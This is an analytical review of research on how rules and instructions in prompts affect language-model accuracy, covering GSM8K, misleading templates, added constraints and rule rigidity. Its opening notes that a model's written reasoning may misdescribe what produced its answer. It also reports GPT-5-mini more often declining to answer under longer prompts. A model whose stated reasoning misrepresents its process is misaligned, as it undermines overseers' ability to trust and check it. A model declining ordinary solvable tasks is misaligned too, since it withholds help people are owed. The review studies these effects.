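A model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, may leave out or misdescribe what led to that answer, so reading it is not a substitute for a test. Under Khan's rules, GPT-5 wrote that "older than" might be an additive comparison. This looks like literal reading, but it may not explain the model's answer.

In the phone transcript, GPT-5 appears to read both comparisons additively in its reasoning but only one of them additively in its answer. Khan sorted errors into types by reading transcripts like this one, so the counts of over-literal errors are only as reliable as the transcripts.

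*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) reviews several earlier reasons for caution about treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its internal reasoning. In 2022, Ye and Durrett found that explanations written by GPT-3 and similar models were often inconsistent or factually wrong, and concluded that a model's internal reasoning does not always match them. In the same year, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh gave models worked examples with corrupted symbols, and the models did about as well as with intact ones. Current models have had much more training in written reasoning, so what they write may match their internal reasoning more closely, but this can be checked and should not be assumed.

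As a check, a researcher could change "Ben's phone is 3 years old" to "Ben's phone is 2 years old" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 8, the written step influences the answer. This wouldn't explain why the model wrote 3, which is what we most want to know. Chains of thought are probably most useful for suggesting which rule to remove first.

### Misleading instructions, given to models and then to people

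Researchers were testing models with deliberately bad instructions well before over-specified prompts became a concern. The best-known early study is Webson and Pavlick's *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021). Its main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the passage and the sentence. Some asked a sensible question, such as whether we are "justified in saying" the second sentence. Misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the passage was sports news. Irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, for example that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

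The models then learned the task from a small number of labelled examples, usually 4 to 256. Webson and Pavlick reasoned that if a model uses instructions as people do, it should do better with a sensible question than with a misleading or irrelevant one. But models learned just as fast from the irrelevant templates as from the sensible ones, at sizes from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The misleading templates gave more mixed results, but many also worked about as well as the sensible ones.

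One result is especially clear because the researchers calculated the score that literal obedience would produce. T0++, an extensively instruction-tuned model, was given no examples. When the template asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, T0++ scored 78 per cent on the inference task, the same as with a sensible question. Every sentence in the set was grammatical, so a model that followed the template literally would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7 per cent. T0++ was evidently judging inference even when the template asked about grammar.

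Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models might understand the instructions but ignore them. They rejected the simplest version of this idea because models that ignored the text completely would have done equally well with every kind of template, whereas most did far worse with no instruction text. They concluded that it was seriously doubtful whether models understand prompts the way people do.

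That conclusion depended on an untested assumption about people. Webson and Pavlick wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a human scoring 72%" with a template whose only guidance was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Two years later, Webson and colleagues gave a lightly edited version of the complaint to people, who scored 79%.

The follow-up collected 597 responses online and dropped 93 from people who had rushed. Each participant saw one test question without preparation, then four more that checked whether they could do the tasks involved. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences for which following the instruction and judging inference always gave opposite answers. In one, the passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. Participants must say whether it shares lots of similar words with the sentence "A Female rabbit is called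 a buck?" The answer is yes if they compare the words, but no if they judge whether the sentence follows from the passage.

People ignored irrelevant remarks much as the models did, and judged inference by default. But when an instruction gave them a different task, they generally did it. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored zero on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100 per cent on inference, which means they had not done what the prompt asked, and two other models scored 60 per cent. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot from one prompt to another.

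Webson and colleagues therefore withdrew half of the earlier argument. They no longer count good performance with an irrelevant prompt against a model, because people also perform well with such prompts, but they still count it against a model if it does the usual task when the prompt asks for a different one.

People also differed in how they read the instructions. In a small pilot, students answered 32 consecutive questions with the same instruction. Some had to say whether sentences were grammatical, and began to suspect that the question meant something else because every sentence was grammatical. One decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement", while others took the question literally.

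The phone question also needs to be tested on people, because Khan compared only prompts and models. If a good share of people also answered 12 after reading a rule against common sense, GPT-5's answer would look like a reasonable response to a strange prompt. The case that GPT-5 was too literal would be much stronger if almost nobody gave that answer.

### Counterintuitive instructions since then

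Later studies mostly replace the misleading question with an explicit instruction to do something unusual. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes an early example, a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT had to track ten boxes and ten keys as an agent opened the boxes and took the keys. In some versions, the instructions reversed the usual meanings, so that "True" meant a box had not been opened.

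With ordinary English labels, ChatGPT got all 20 facts right at only 0 to 10 per cent of steps, down from 22 to 36 per cent. Even a small error rate on individual facts lowers this measure sharply. A model that gets each fact right 92 per cent of the time will get all 20 right only about 19 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. ChatGPT still got 69 to 84 per cent of individual facts right under the reversed meanings. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and sticking to the usual meanings would have scored close to zero. So ChatGPT was applying the strange rule most of the time and lapsing on some facts, which the stricter measure made look like a failure to understand the rule.

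Farajidizaji and Raina tested how such lapses change with model size, using five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the same questions with a normal instruction and an unusual one: choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. They counted a failure only when a model gave the usual answer to a question it had solved under the normal instruction. Without that condition, a model that chose a wrong option because it couldn't find the right one would seem to be following the unusual instruction.

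When asked to choose a wrong option on reading-comprehension questions for middle-school students, the smallest model failed 96 per cent of the time and the largest only 4 per cent. The trend was similar on most other datasets. The main exception was MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, where the failure rate rose from 5 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model to 18 per cent for the largest, even though the largest solved 97 per cent of the problems when asked normally. All five models belong to one family, and the researchers switched off their extended reasoning.

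The arithmetic results also have a gap that the first of the six tests would close. Farajidizaji and Raina checked whether a model had returned the original answer, but their failure rate does not measure whether the model had doubled that answer. A model that should have turned 12 into 24 but said 20 would not count as a failure. Low failure rates on these problems therefore show only that models usually avoided the original answer, not that they followed the instruction correctly.

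The broadest of these tests is *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Its instructions run against the habits models pick up from their training examples. A prompt might ask for ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks, for code without comments, or for answers to ten easy questions with exactly five answers wrong. Among the models available at the time, OpenAI's o3 did best in English, with 75.7 out of 100. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering beat those that didn't. One version without reasoning ranked fifth on an ordinary instruction-following benchmark but fifteenth on this one.

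These results suggest that larger models, and models that reason first, are better at setting aside a habit when told to. This helps somewhat in interpreting Khan's results, since a model that follows strange instructions more closely will also follow a misguided rule more closely. But in most of these tests the strange instruction is the intended task, so a model that understands what the writer wants and a model that only carries out the words will both choose the wrong option when told to, and pass.

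One group of questions in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues separates literal rule-following from reasoning errors. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the prompt asks how many they make in total in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good reply points out that none of them is right. The model has to depart from the form of the question to serve its purpose, which is almost the opposite of what the rest of the benchmark rewards.

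On questions that offer only wrong options, the largest Qwen3 model scored 34.8 in English without reasoning and 5.9 with it, although reasoning raised its overall English score from 40.3 to 54.2. The same pattern appears in Chinese, and in a smaller Qwen3 model in both languages. There are only 45 such questions in each language, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. GPT-5, which also reasons, scored 60. Still, the Qwen3 versions that were better at following odd instructions were more likely to accept a set of wrong options without objecting, which the overall score doesn't show.

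## Experiments that add rules to problems a model can already solve

Researchers can test whether rules hurt a model by adding them to problems it usually solves. In October 2025, Khan added rules that were supposed to help, and in January 2026, Qi and colleagues added constraints that should have made no difference. Capable models got more problems wrong in both studies, but the two kinds of rule can cause errors in different ways, and some of the reported losses were probably not caused by rules.

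### Khan's three prompts

Khan posed problems from GSM8K's test set in three ways. One prompt was the bare question. Another asked the model to think step by step, give its reasoning first and then state the answer clearly. The third, which Khan calls "Sculpting", told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules:

1. Use only the numbers and relationships in the problem.
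2. Don't use outside common sense or real-world knowledge that the problem doesn't provide.
3. Break the calculation into steps and show all the arithmetic.
4. Write "Final Answer:" before the answer.

Rules 3 and 4 roughly repeat instructions in the step-by-step prompt. The first two rules and the grand job title are new. Khan chose them after seeing weaker models bring irrelevant facts into problems and make unjustified assumptions, and expected stronger models to benefit too.

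An appendix gives a longer version of rule 2, with an example. If a problem mentions cookies, the model is supposed to know only that they are countable, not that they are edible. Khan describes the appendix as the exact text, so the models probably received this stranger version.

| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
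| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this pattern the Prompting Inversion. Khan argues that the rules stop GPT-4o from making plausible but wrong assumptions, but force GPT-5 into unnatural readings because it already understands ordinary language well. Khan predicts that the best prompts will get simpler as models improve, and recommends using the rules for a model that scores below 90 per cent on a trial set, using the plain request for one that scores above 95 per cent, and testing both for one that scores in between.

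### How far the numbers support a reversal

The paired comparisons earlier showed that the harm to GPT-5 relative to the step-by-step prompt is well supported, but the benefit to GPT-4o is not. Unpaired tests lead to the same conclusion. By chance alone, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4o's 97 against 93 would occur with a probability of about 0.3 (Fisher's exact test). For GPT-5's 1,269 against 1,238 on the full set, the probability is about 0.005.

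GPT-4o did better with the rules than with the bare question, by 97 to 88, a gap that chance would produce only about 3 per cent of the time. But the rules include an instruction to work in steps, and that instruction alone may explain the improvement.

A noisy result for GPT-4o doesn't rule out an inversion, because the claim is that the effect of the rules changed between models. Among problems where the two prompts disagreed, the prompt with rules did better on all four with GPT-4o, while with GPT-5 the split was at best 79 to 48 against it. If the rules had the same effect on both models, a contrast this strong would appear only about 2 per cent of the time. The effect probably did change, although the comparison uses 100 problems for GPT-4o and 1,317 for GPT-5.

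It is less clear that GPT-5 became more literal. Khan classified only the errors on the 100-problem sample. Under the rules, GPT-5 made three errors there, two labelled "hyper-literalism" and one "over-constraint". GPT-4o also made three, including one of each type. So the rules seem to have caused two such errors in the older model and three in the newer one, which is no real difference. Nobody has classified the other 76 errors that GPT-5 made under the rules on the full set.

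The number of errors that the rules could prevent changed much more. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o made seven errors, and Khan attributes five of them to misread wording or irrelevant knowledge. GPT-5 made one error in total. A rule that prevents five errors and causes two raises accuracy, but the same rule lowers it when there are no errors left to prevent. This would explain an inversion even if GPT-5 followed instructions no more literally than GPT-4o.

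GPT-5 got 1,238 problems right with the bare question and the same number with the four rules. An exact tie is plausible. If only one of the two prompts led to a right answer on 60 problems, an even split would happen by chance about one time in ten. With the rules, GPT-5 therefore lost the gain from step-by-step prompting but did no worse than with the bare question. Someone who had been using the rules would have to replace them with a request for step-by-step reasoning, not just delete them, to get more problems right.

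### A rule against common sense

The content of rule 2 may cause much of the trouble. Word problems depend on common sense. If a problem gives a daily amount and asks for a weekly total, the solver needs to know that a week has seven days, which the problem doesn't mention. Rules 1 and 2, taken strictly, make that problem impossible. GPT-5 still solved 94 per cent of the set, so it must have used ordinary knowledge where it needed to, despite the rules. The experiment is good evidence that one misguided rule can do harm, but much weaker evidence about detailed prompts in general, because most of them don't forbid the model to use what it knows.

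Literal reading sometimes gave the right answer. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o first reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine bags and $18. Under the rules, it read "per invited guest" literally and got the correct answer, 12 bags and $24.

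Khan quotes three failures by GPT-5 under the rules. Only the phone-age answer discussed earlier looks like the result of literal reading. In another problem, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 replied that the price might mean $2 a cup or $30 for the day, and that it couldn't determine the total. But the problem gives only one price, $2, and GPT-5 had calculated the $30 itself, so a strict reader would have the least reason to take $30 as the price. Khan presents this case as a rejected inference caused by the rules, yet the table of error types lists no errors of that type under the rules and one with the step-by-step prompt.

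In the third failure, a $40 shirt is 25 per cent off, with another 10 per cent off the sale price. GPT-5 stopped at $30 because the problem gave no dollar amount for the second discount. But Rule 1 allows the use of relationships in the problem as well as numbers, and "10 per cent off the sale price" is a relationship, so applying the rule literally and correctly still gives $27. The rules may well have triggered the mistake, but GPT-5 misapplied Rule 1, which is closer to a reasoning error than to literal following.

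### Problems with the examples, the model and the answer key

Two of the four problems that Khan uses to illustrate how the rules helped GPT-4o don't show any improvement, because the model reached the right answer with both prompts. One is about sprints and the other is about cars in a traffic jam.

The fourth example is the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, in which each term is supposedly the previous term plus its own position. The numbers don't fit that rule, which would make the second term 4. The gaps between the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next term should be 17, the answer GPT-4o gave with the step-by-step prompt. Khan marks this wrong and accepts 18, which follows from the faulty rule. Khan also labels the example as problem 42 of GSM8K's test set, but that problem is about Grandma Jones's apple pies. The phone and traffic problems do appear at the positions Khan gives. The lemonade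 and shirt examples are worth checking in the dataset before anyone relies on them.

The sample of 100 problems, which Khan describes as random, was also most likely just the first hundred. All seven problem numbers quoted in the paper are below 100, which would almost never happen in a random draw from 1,317. This doesn't make the comparison between prompts unfair, but it makes the hundred a less reliable guide to the rest.

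The model behind the GPT-5 results is also uncertain. Khan identifies it as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan also reports running every model at temperature 0, which turns off random choice, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025) report in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. If so, the answers did involve chance, and repeating the run would give somewhat different totals. Khan names a public repository for the code and data. If it includes the individual replies, they should settle most of these questions, including how many problems were answered incorrectly under both prompts.

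GSM8K has faults of its own, which matter when a model gets about 95 per cent of it right. Estimates of how many vary a good deal:

- *KisMATH* (2025) reports 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers among 1,000 random problems, or about 2 per cent. These came to light where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key.
- Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 problems to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected one answer, which makes 9 per cent, although their introduction puts the figure at 5.

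Vendrow and colleagues point out that even the higher estimate is a lower bound, because this method misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to choose the reading that matches the answer key. At 2 to 9 per cent, between 26 and 119 of the 1,317 problems would be faulty. GPT-5 missed 48 problems with the step-by-step prompt and 79 with the rules, so faulty questions could account for a large part of either total.

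A wrong answer in the key has little effect on the comparison, because a correct solution is marked wrong under any prompt. Ambiguous questions matter more, because a rule against common sense can move a model from one defensible reading to another, and only one matches the key. Some questions have no good reading. In one that Vendrow and colleagues removed, a farmer has ten stalls of cows and adds an equal number of new cows to each of "the twenty stalls".

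The scoring program can add errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a GSM8K grader that takes the last number in a reply, as Khan's first program did. It rejects "3 PM" when the key has "15:00", and sometimes picks up a number that the reply repeats from the question. Khan's corrected program takes the first number after the words "Final Answer:", and uses the last number in the reply only if it finds neither those words nor a boxed answer. So it scores replies to the four rules mainly by one method and may score many of the others by another. Khan reports that it read more than 99 per cent of replies successfully, which leaves up to 13 failures per prompt on the full set. Those failures are too few to produce the 31-problem gap, but they could change its size.

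The experiment could be rerun on GSM8K-Platinum, which *SWI* (2025) describes as a revision of the full GSM8K test set that corrects wrong labels and removes badly written questions, mostly ambiguous ones. If the gap nearly disappeared, the rules would mainly be changing how GPT-5 reads ambiguous questions. It would be more worrying if the gap stayed the same size, because the rules would then be making its answers to clear questions worse.

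### Constraints taken from a model's own correct answers

Qi and colleagues took every constraint from a correct answer the model had already given, to avoid rules that could mislead it. If the answer had 20 sentences, for example, a constraint might require at least 18. That answer met all the constraints, so in principle the model could produce another correct answer that did.

Their measure, SustainScore, is the percentage of previously solved problems that the model still solves with the constraints attached:

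SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)), over the problems x that M solved without constraints

Here M is the model, x is a problem and C is the set of constraints taken from M's own answer to x. J is 1 if the new answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems, and then 72 of those 80 with constraints, scores 90. Because the score only counts problems the model solved without constraints, a weak model can in principle score as well as a strong one.

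Each problem came with five constraints in random order, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure. Programs extracted the lengths and keywords, and the language model Qwen3-32B wrote the other three constraints. The test covered 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several sources, and just over 300 programming tasks.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code | Overall |
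|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |

Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters scored between 64.9 and 82.3 overall. Skill at following instructions did not guarantee a good result. GPT-4.1 mini followed 90.9 per cent of instructions on IFEval, a standard benchmark of checkable constraints, but when Qi and colleagues added constraints to programming tasks it had already solved, it failed almost half of them.

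Qi and colleagues found the same contrast in a separate experiment, which gave eight models mathematics problems with between one and 16 required keywords. The models satisfied more than 94 per cent of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84 per cent of the problems. Most of the decline in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and accuracy then levelled off. If each constraint used up a fixed share of a model's capacity, we would expect accuracy to keep falling.

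### How much of the loss is interference

A score can fall below 100 even if the constraints did no harm. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, however they are worded. It solves about 90 the first time. If a researcher rewords those 90, the model will solve about 81 of them, for a score of 90, although the new wording was no harder. The first round selects some problems that the model solved partly by luck, and that luck may not repeat when the prompt changes.

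Qi and colleagues ran a control that measures this. They had each mathematics problem rewritten to match the length of the version with constraints, without changing its meaning. They call the resulting drop negligible, but it is about as large as the further drop with constraints:

| Model | Longer rewording | With constraints | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
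| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

Qwen3-32B, for example, falls to 95.5 with rewording alone and to 91.3 with constraints, so the constraints account for about four of the nearly nine points lost. On average, the six models lose 5.4 points to rewording and another 5.2 to constraints. All six do worse with constraints than with rewording alone, so interference in mathematics is probably real, but it accounts for only about half of the total drop.

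The control didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 3.3 points in mathematics. That loss is within the range that the other models lost from rewording alone, so it isn't evidence of interference. The control also didn't cover the multi-step questions or code, where the losses were largest and a correction would be most useful.

Some of the remaining loss comes from how the tests mark answers. Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures and describe two main types. A reasoning error is a mistake in the working. In an output specification error, the model finds the core solution but misses something about the required output, such as a unit, a format or a special case. Many output specification errors are correct mathematical answers that an automatic checker rejects because of their format. Models that reason at length made more output specification errors, while models that answer directly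 made more reasoning errors.

One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures is a clear reasoning error that no reading of the constraints, however literal, would explain. Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46, and the task was to find the total. The constraints included avoiding the word "metal" and writing at least 18 sentences. Claude worked out all three numbers correctly, wrote "40 + 36 + 46 = 86", added a verification paragraph that didn't recheck the sum, and answered 86 instead of 122. Bo and Rani have 86 between them, so Claude may have left out Monic's 36.

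The example for the other error type is messier, because the constraint led the model to break another part of the request rather than only distracting it. The task required a function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, and a constraint required the word "close" in the function or variable names. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct logic but renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`, which counted as a failure. It could have met both requirements by keeping the function name and putting "close" in a variable name.

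That case suggests that not every constraint was as harmless as the design requires. When Qi and colleagues checked 200 generated constraints by hand, 195 matched the original answer, an error rate of 2.5 per cent. Each problem carried five constraints, so if errors were independent, about 12 per cent of problems would have had at least one constraint that the model's correct answer didn't meet. Many of these would do no damage, though some could. Replies were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length about the constraints might have run out of room before it answered.

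Some simple remedies didn't help much. When one version of the prompt told the six models in the control to put the correct solution first and the constraints second, their average mathematics score rose only from 89.4 to 89.9. This fits interference better than obedience, because a model that sacrificed correct answers to satisfy rules should do better once the prompt puts correctness first. When the rules don't conflict with the correct answer, the model has nothing to prioritise, so the extra instruction can't help much.

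### What the attention measure shows

Qi and colleagues looked for a cause inside seven models. At each step of writing an answer, they took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the model's attention. They divided the share of constraint tokens in that set by their share of the whole text so far. If constraints make up 10 per cent of the text but 20 per cent of the high-attention tokens, the score is two. They averaged this score over the attention calculations in the model's last four layers.

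Failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. This is a correlation, and a model could attend more to the constraints because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The score also rises as a reply gets longer, even if attention to the constraints stays steady, because the constraints become a smaller share of the text. If failed replies tend to be longer, their length could explain part of the gap.

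A more convincing test would be to reduce the attention a model gives to the constraints partway through an answer and see whether it solves more problems. If it did, excess attention would be a likely cause of its failures.

### Why harmless rules and misleading rules need separate tests

A harmless constraint can't mislead a literal reader. Someone who avoids the word "metal" and writes 18 sentences, as instructed, still finds that there are 122 crabs. If such a constraint really lowers a model's performance, the cause is therefore interference. SustainScore measures this interference along with the effects of rewording and marking. It doesn't measure how often a model would follow a rule that defeats the purpose of the task, such as ordering five pizzas for the party, so even a model that scores 100 could do this.

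Khan's prompt includes harmless rules to show the arithmetic and mark the final answer, but its ban on common sense can change how a model reads the question. A drop in performance with all four rules in place could therefore come from interference, literal following or both.

GPT-5 solved 1,269 problems with the step-by-step prompt. With the rules, it still solved between 93.8 and 97.6 per cent of those, which is the equivalent of its SustainScore. The higher figure assumes that it solved none of the 48 problems it had previously missed, and the lower figure assumes that it solved all of them. In mathematics, with constraints designed to be harmless, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a SustainScore of 96.7 and Qwen3-235B had one of 97.8.

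So GPT-5's entire drop is about as large as we might expect if the rules had merely been extra text. The comparison is rough, because some of the problems Qi and colleagues used come from mathematics olympiads and are much harder than GSM8K. But the size of the drop gives no reason to think GPT-5 was reading literally. The argument for that depends on the kinds of errors it made, and Khan classified only three.

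### A puzzle on which detailed procedure helped

A study from a month later provides a counterexample to Khan's broader prediction that stronger models need less guidance. Schepanowski and Ling tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. They gave each model the same 50 random puzzles and didn't allow it to write code.

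The plain prompt explained the puzzle and asked only for a list of moves. A second prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and included three worked examples. A third used the same examples to demonstrate a search procedure, prescribing far more of the method than any of Khan's rules did. It told the model to score each position by adding the number of moves made so far to the total distance of the tiles from their proper places, and to keep a record of positions already seen.

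GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest performer, solved about 8 per cent of the puzzles with the plain prompt, 22 per cent with worked examples and 30 per cent with the search procedure. GPT-5-mini also started at 8 per cent but did worse with both longer prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, with the plain prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

GPT-5-Thinking's improvement from four puzzles to 15 out of 50 would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. The declines in GPT-5-mini, from four puzzles to at least one, and Gemini, from one to none, could easily be chance. Schepanowski and Ling found a clearer change in how GPT-5-mini responded to the longer prompts. It much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

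The difference from GSM8K probably comes more from the task than from the model. GPT-5 could already solve nearly all the school mathematics problems, so a prescribed method could not help much. It could solve very few sliding puzzles, and the procedure gave it a workable way to choose moves and keep track of the board. Under Khan's rule of thumb, which depends on a model's score on the task, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini should both get more structure here because they started from the same score, but only GPT-5-Thinking benefited. A model may need to be fairly capable before it can carry out a complicated procedure. Every model in these three studies dates from 2025 or earlier, so guidance may stop being useful at a different point for later models.

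More detail didn't always help GPT-5-Thinking either. Schepanowski and Ling gave models up to three more attempts at the puzzles they had failed, continuing from the last valid position. The models received either no feedback, a description of the mistake, or that description plus the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate reached 68 per cent with the search procedure and the fullest feedback. With the worked examples, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed, as did GPT-5-mini's.

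In a final experiment, the prompt listed the valid moves at each turn, gave the previous move and told the model not to undo it. The model had to reply with a single number. No model solved any puzzles this way. In all 50 of its runs, GPT-5-Thinking returned to a position it had already visited.

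## Experiments in which following the rule stops serving its purpose

A rule that was good advice when it was written can become bad advice if circumstances change or a case comes up that the writer didn't foresee. Following it then leads to a worse result, whereas the constraints that Qi and colleagues used were harmless to follow. Psychologists have studied how people behave in this situation for about half a century, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models.

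### People who are told what to do

Behaviour is rule-governed when it depends on a verbal description of its consequences rather than on direct experience of them. Rules are most useful where learning from experience would be slow or dangerous. Shimoff and Matthews (1980) point out in *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* that nobody would let learner drivers discover the safety rules through the consequences of reckless driving. But people who learned from a rule may adapt more slowly when the consequences change.

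Shimoff and Matthews tested this with students who pressed a telegraph key for money. A successful press lit some lamps and let the student collect a point worth one cent. At first, a press could succeed only if it came at least four seconds after the previous one, and even then it had a one-in-four chance. Eight students read an instruction that included "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work" and watched a short demonstration. The experimenters gave the other six no instructions about the key and trained them by shaping, which means rewarding actions that come closer and closer to the desired one.

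Partway through the experiment, the required gap dropped to one second. A student who kept pressing every four seconds would earn just under four cents a minute on average, while one who pressed every second could now earn 15 cents. Four of the six shaped students sped up soon after the change. Of the eight instructed students, three sped up later and five kept pressing slowly.

With only 14 students, the difference in how many ever sped up could easily be due to chance. But four of the six students in one group sped up promptly and none of the eight in the other did, a difference that would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

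The instructed students may have kept to their slow pace partly because they never found out that the payoffs had changed, since someone who always waits four seconds can't discover that one second is enough. But Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981), in *Uninstructed Human Responding*, report that instructed students typically kept to that pace even when they had encountered the new payoffs. In another of the 1980 experiments, students wrote down their guesses about how to earn points. They usually guessed correctly before they changed how they pressed, but many kept pressing in the old way even after that, so people can know what a task requires without acting on it.

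In most later studies, rules slowed adaptation. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 experiments, 11 of which included a comparison group that received no rule. In all 11, people who had received a rule were more likely to persist with behaviour that was no longer rewarded. Six studies with 377 participants gave enough detail to estimate the effect's size, which was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. However, none of the 11 checked whether people in the comparison group had made up their own rules, as people often do. Kissi and colleagues also warn that such unanimous results may mean journals left negative ones unpublished.

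People who do a task well may still fail to adapt when it changes. In *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) gave 55 students a task that rewarded fast pressing at some times and slow pressing at others, then stopped the rewards. Some students had matched their speed to the payoffs before the rewards stopped. Of these, only the students whose instructions couldn't explain the match adapted to the change. The others had apparently been following a rule that happened to be right.

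### A hint that goes out of date

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) adapted this method for language models in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*. On each turn, a model chose whether to play rock-paper-scissors against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 turns, playing the better opponent, say Sam, gave the model a 70 per cent chance of winning, a 15 per cent chance of a tie and a 15 per cent chance of losing. The researchers then reversed the odds for another 40 turns, which made Alex the better choice.

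In half of the conditions, the prompt included a hint about the opponent who was easier to beat at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers also ran each version with and without extended reasoning.

With the hint, all four models showed the kind of insensitivity found in people, but to very different degrees:

- GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid.
- Gemini 3 Flash adapted better to the reversal.
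- Claude Opus 4.5 also adapted better, and Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt describe it as flexible.

Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied by model. All four were leading models in January 2026, so general ability doesn't explain why some adapted and others didn't.

Rigidity is expensive in this game. If the reversal gave Sam a 70 per cent chance of beating the model, a model that stayed with Sam for the last 40 turns would expect six wins, against 28 for one that switched immediately. The evidence for switching also builds up quickly. Each loss to Sam is 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7, times as likely after the reversal as before it, and each win is less likely by the same factor. Ties are equally likely either way. Suppose the next ten games bring seven losses, two wins and a tie:

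(0.70 ÷ 0.15)⁷⁻² ≈ 2,200

These results are about 2,200 times as likely if the odds have reversed as if they haven't. A player who had put the chance of a reversal at one in a thousand should now think the odds have probably reversed.

The persistence could come from obedience, trust in the prompt or slow learning. Obedience fits least well, because "Sam is not very good at this game" isn't an instruction, unless the model took it as a tactful way of saying "choose Sam". Trust seems more likely, since the model may trust its prompt more than its own results. But the calculation shows that a model with ordinary trust in the hint should switch after about ten games, so one that never switches must be treating the hint as almost certain or not using its results properly.

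Slow learning would produce the same behaviour without any hint, and some models do learn slowly in similar games. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets in search of gold, 100 times per game. Each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time. With random variation in the answers turned down, each model chose the same planet at least 80 times in at least 90 per cent of its games. After finding nothing, it switched planets only 3 to 9 per cent of the time. Switching so rarely did not reduce the models' chances of finding gold, because the planets were equally good and never changed, but it would after a reversal.

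*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test that did include a reversal. The test used Centaur, a model designed to imitate participants in psychology experiments. One option paid off 80 per cent of the time for 50 turns and then became the worse one. Centaur was given no misleading hint, yet on average it moved away from that option only weakly, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

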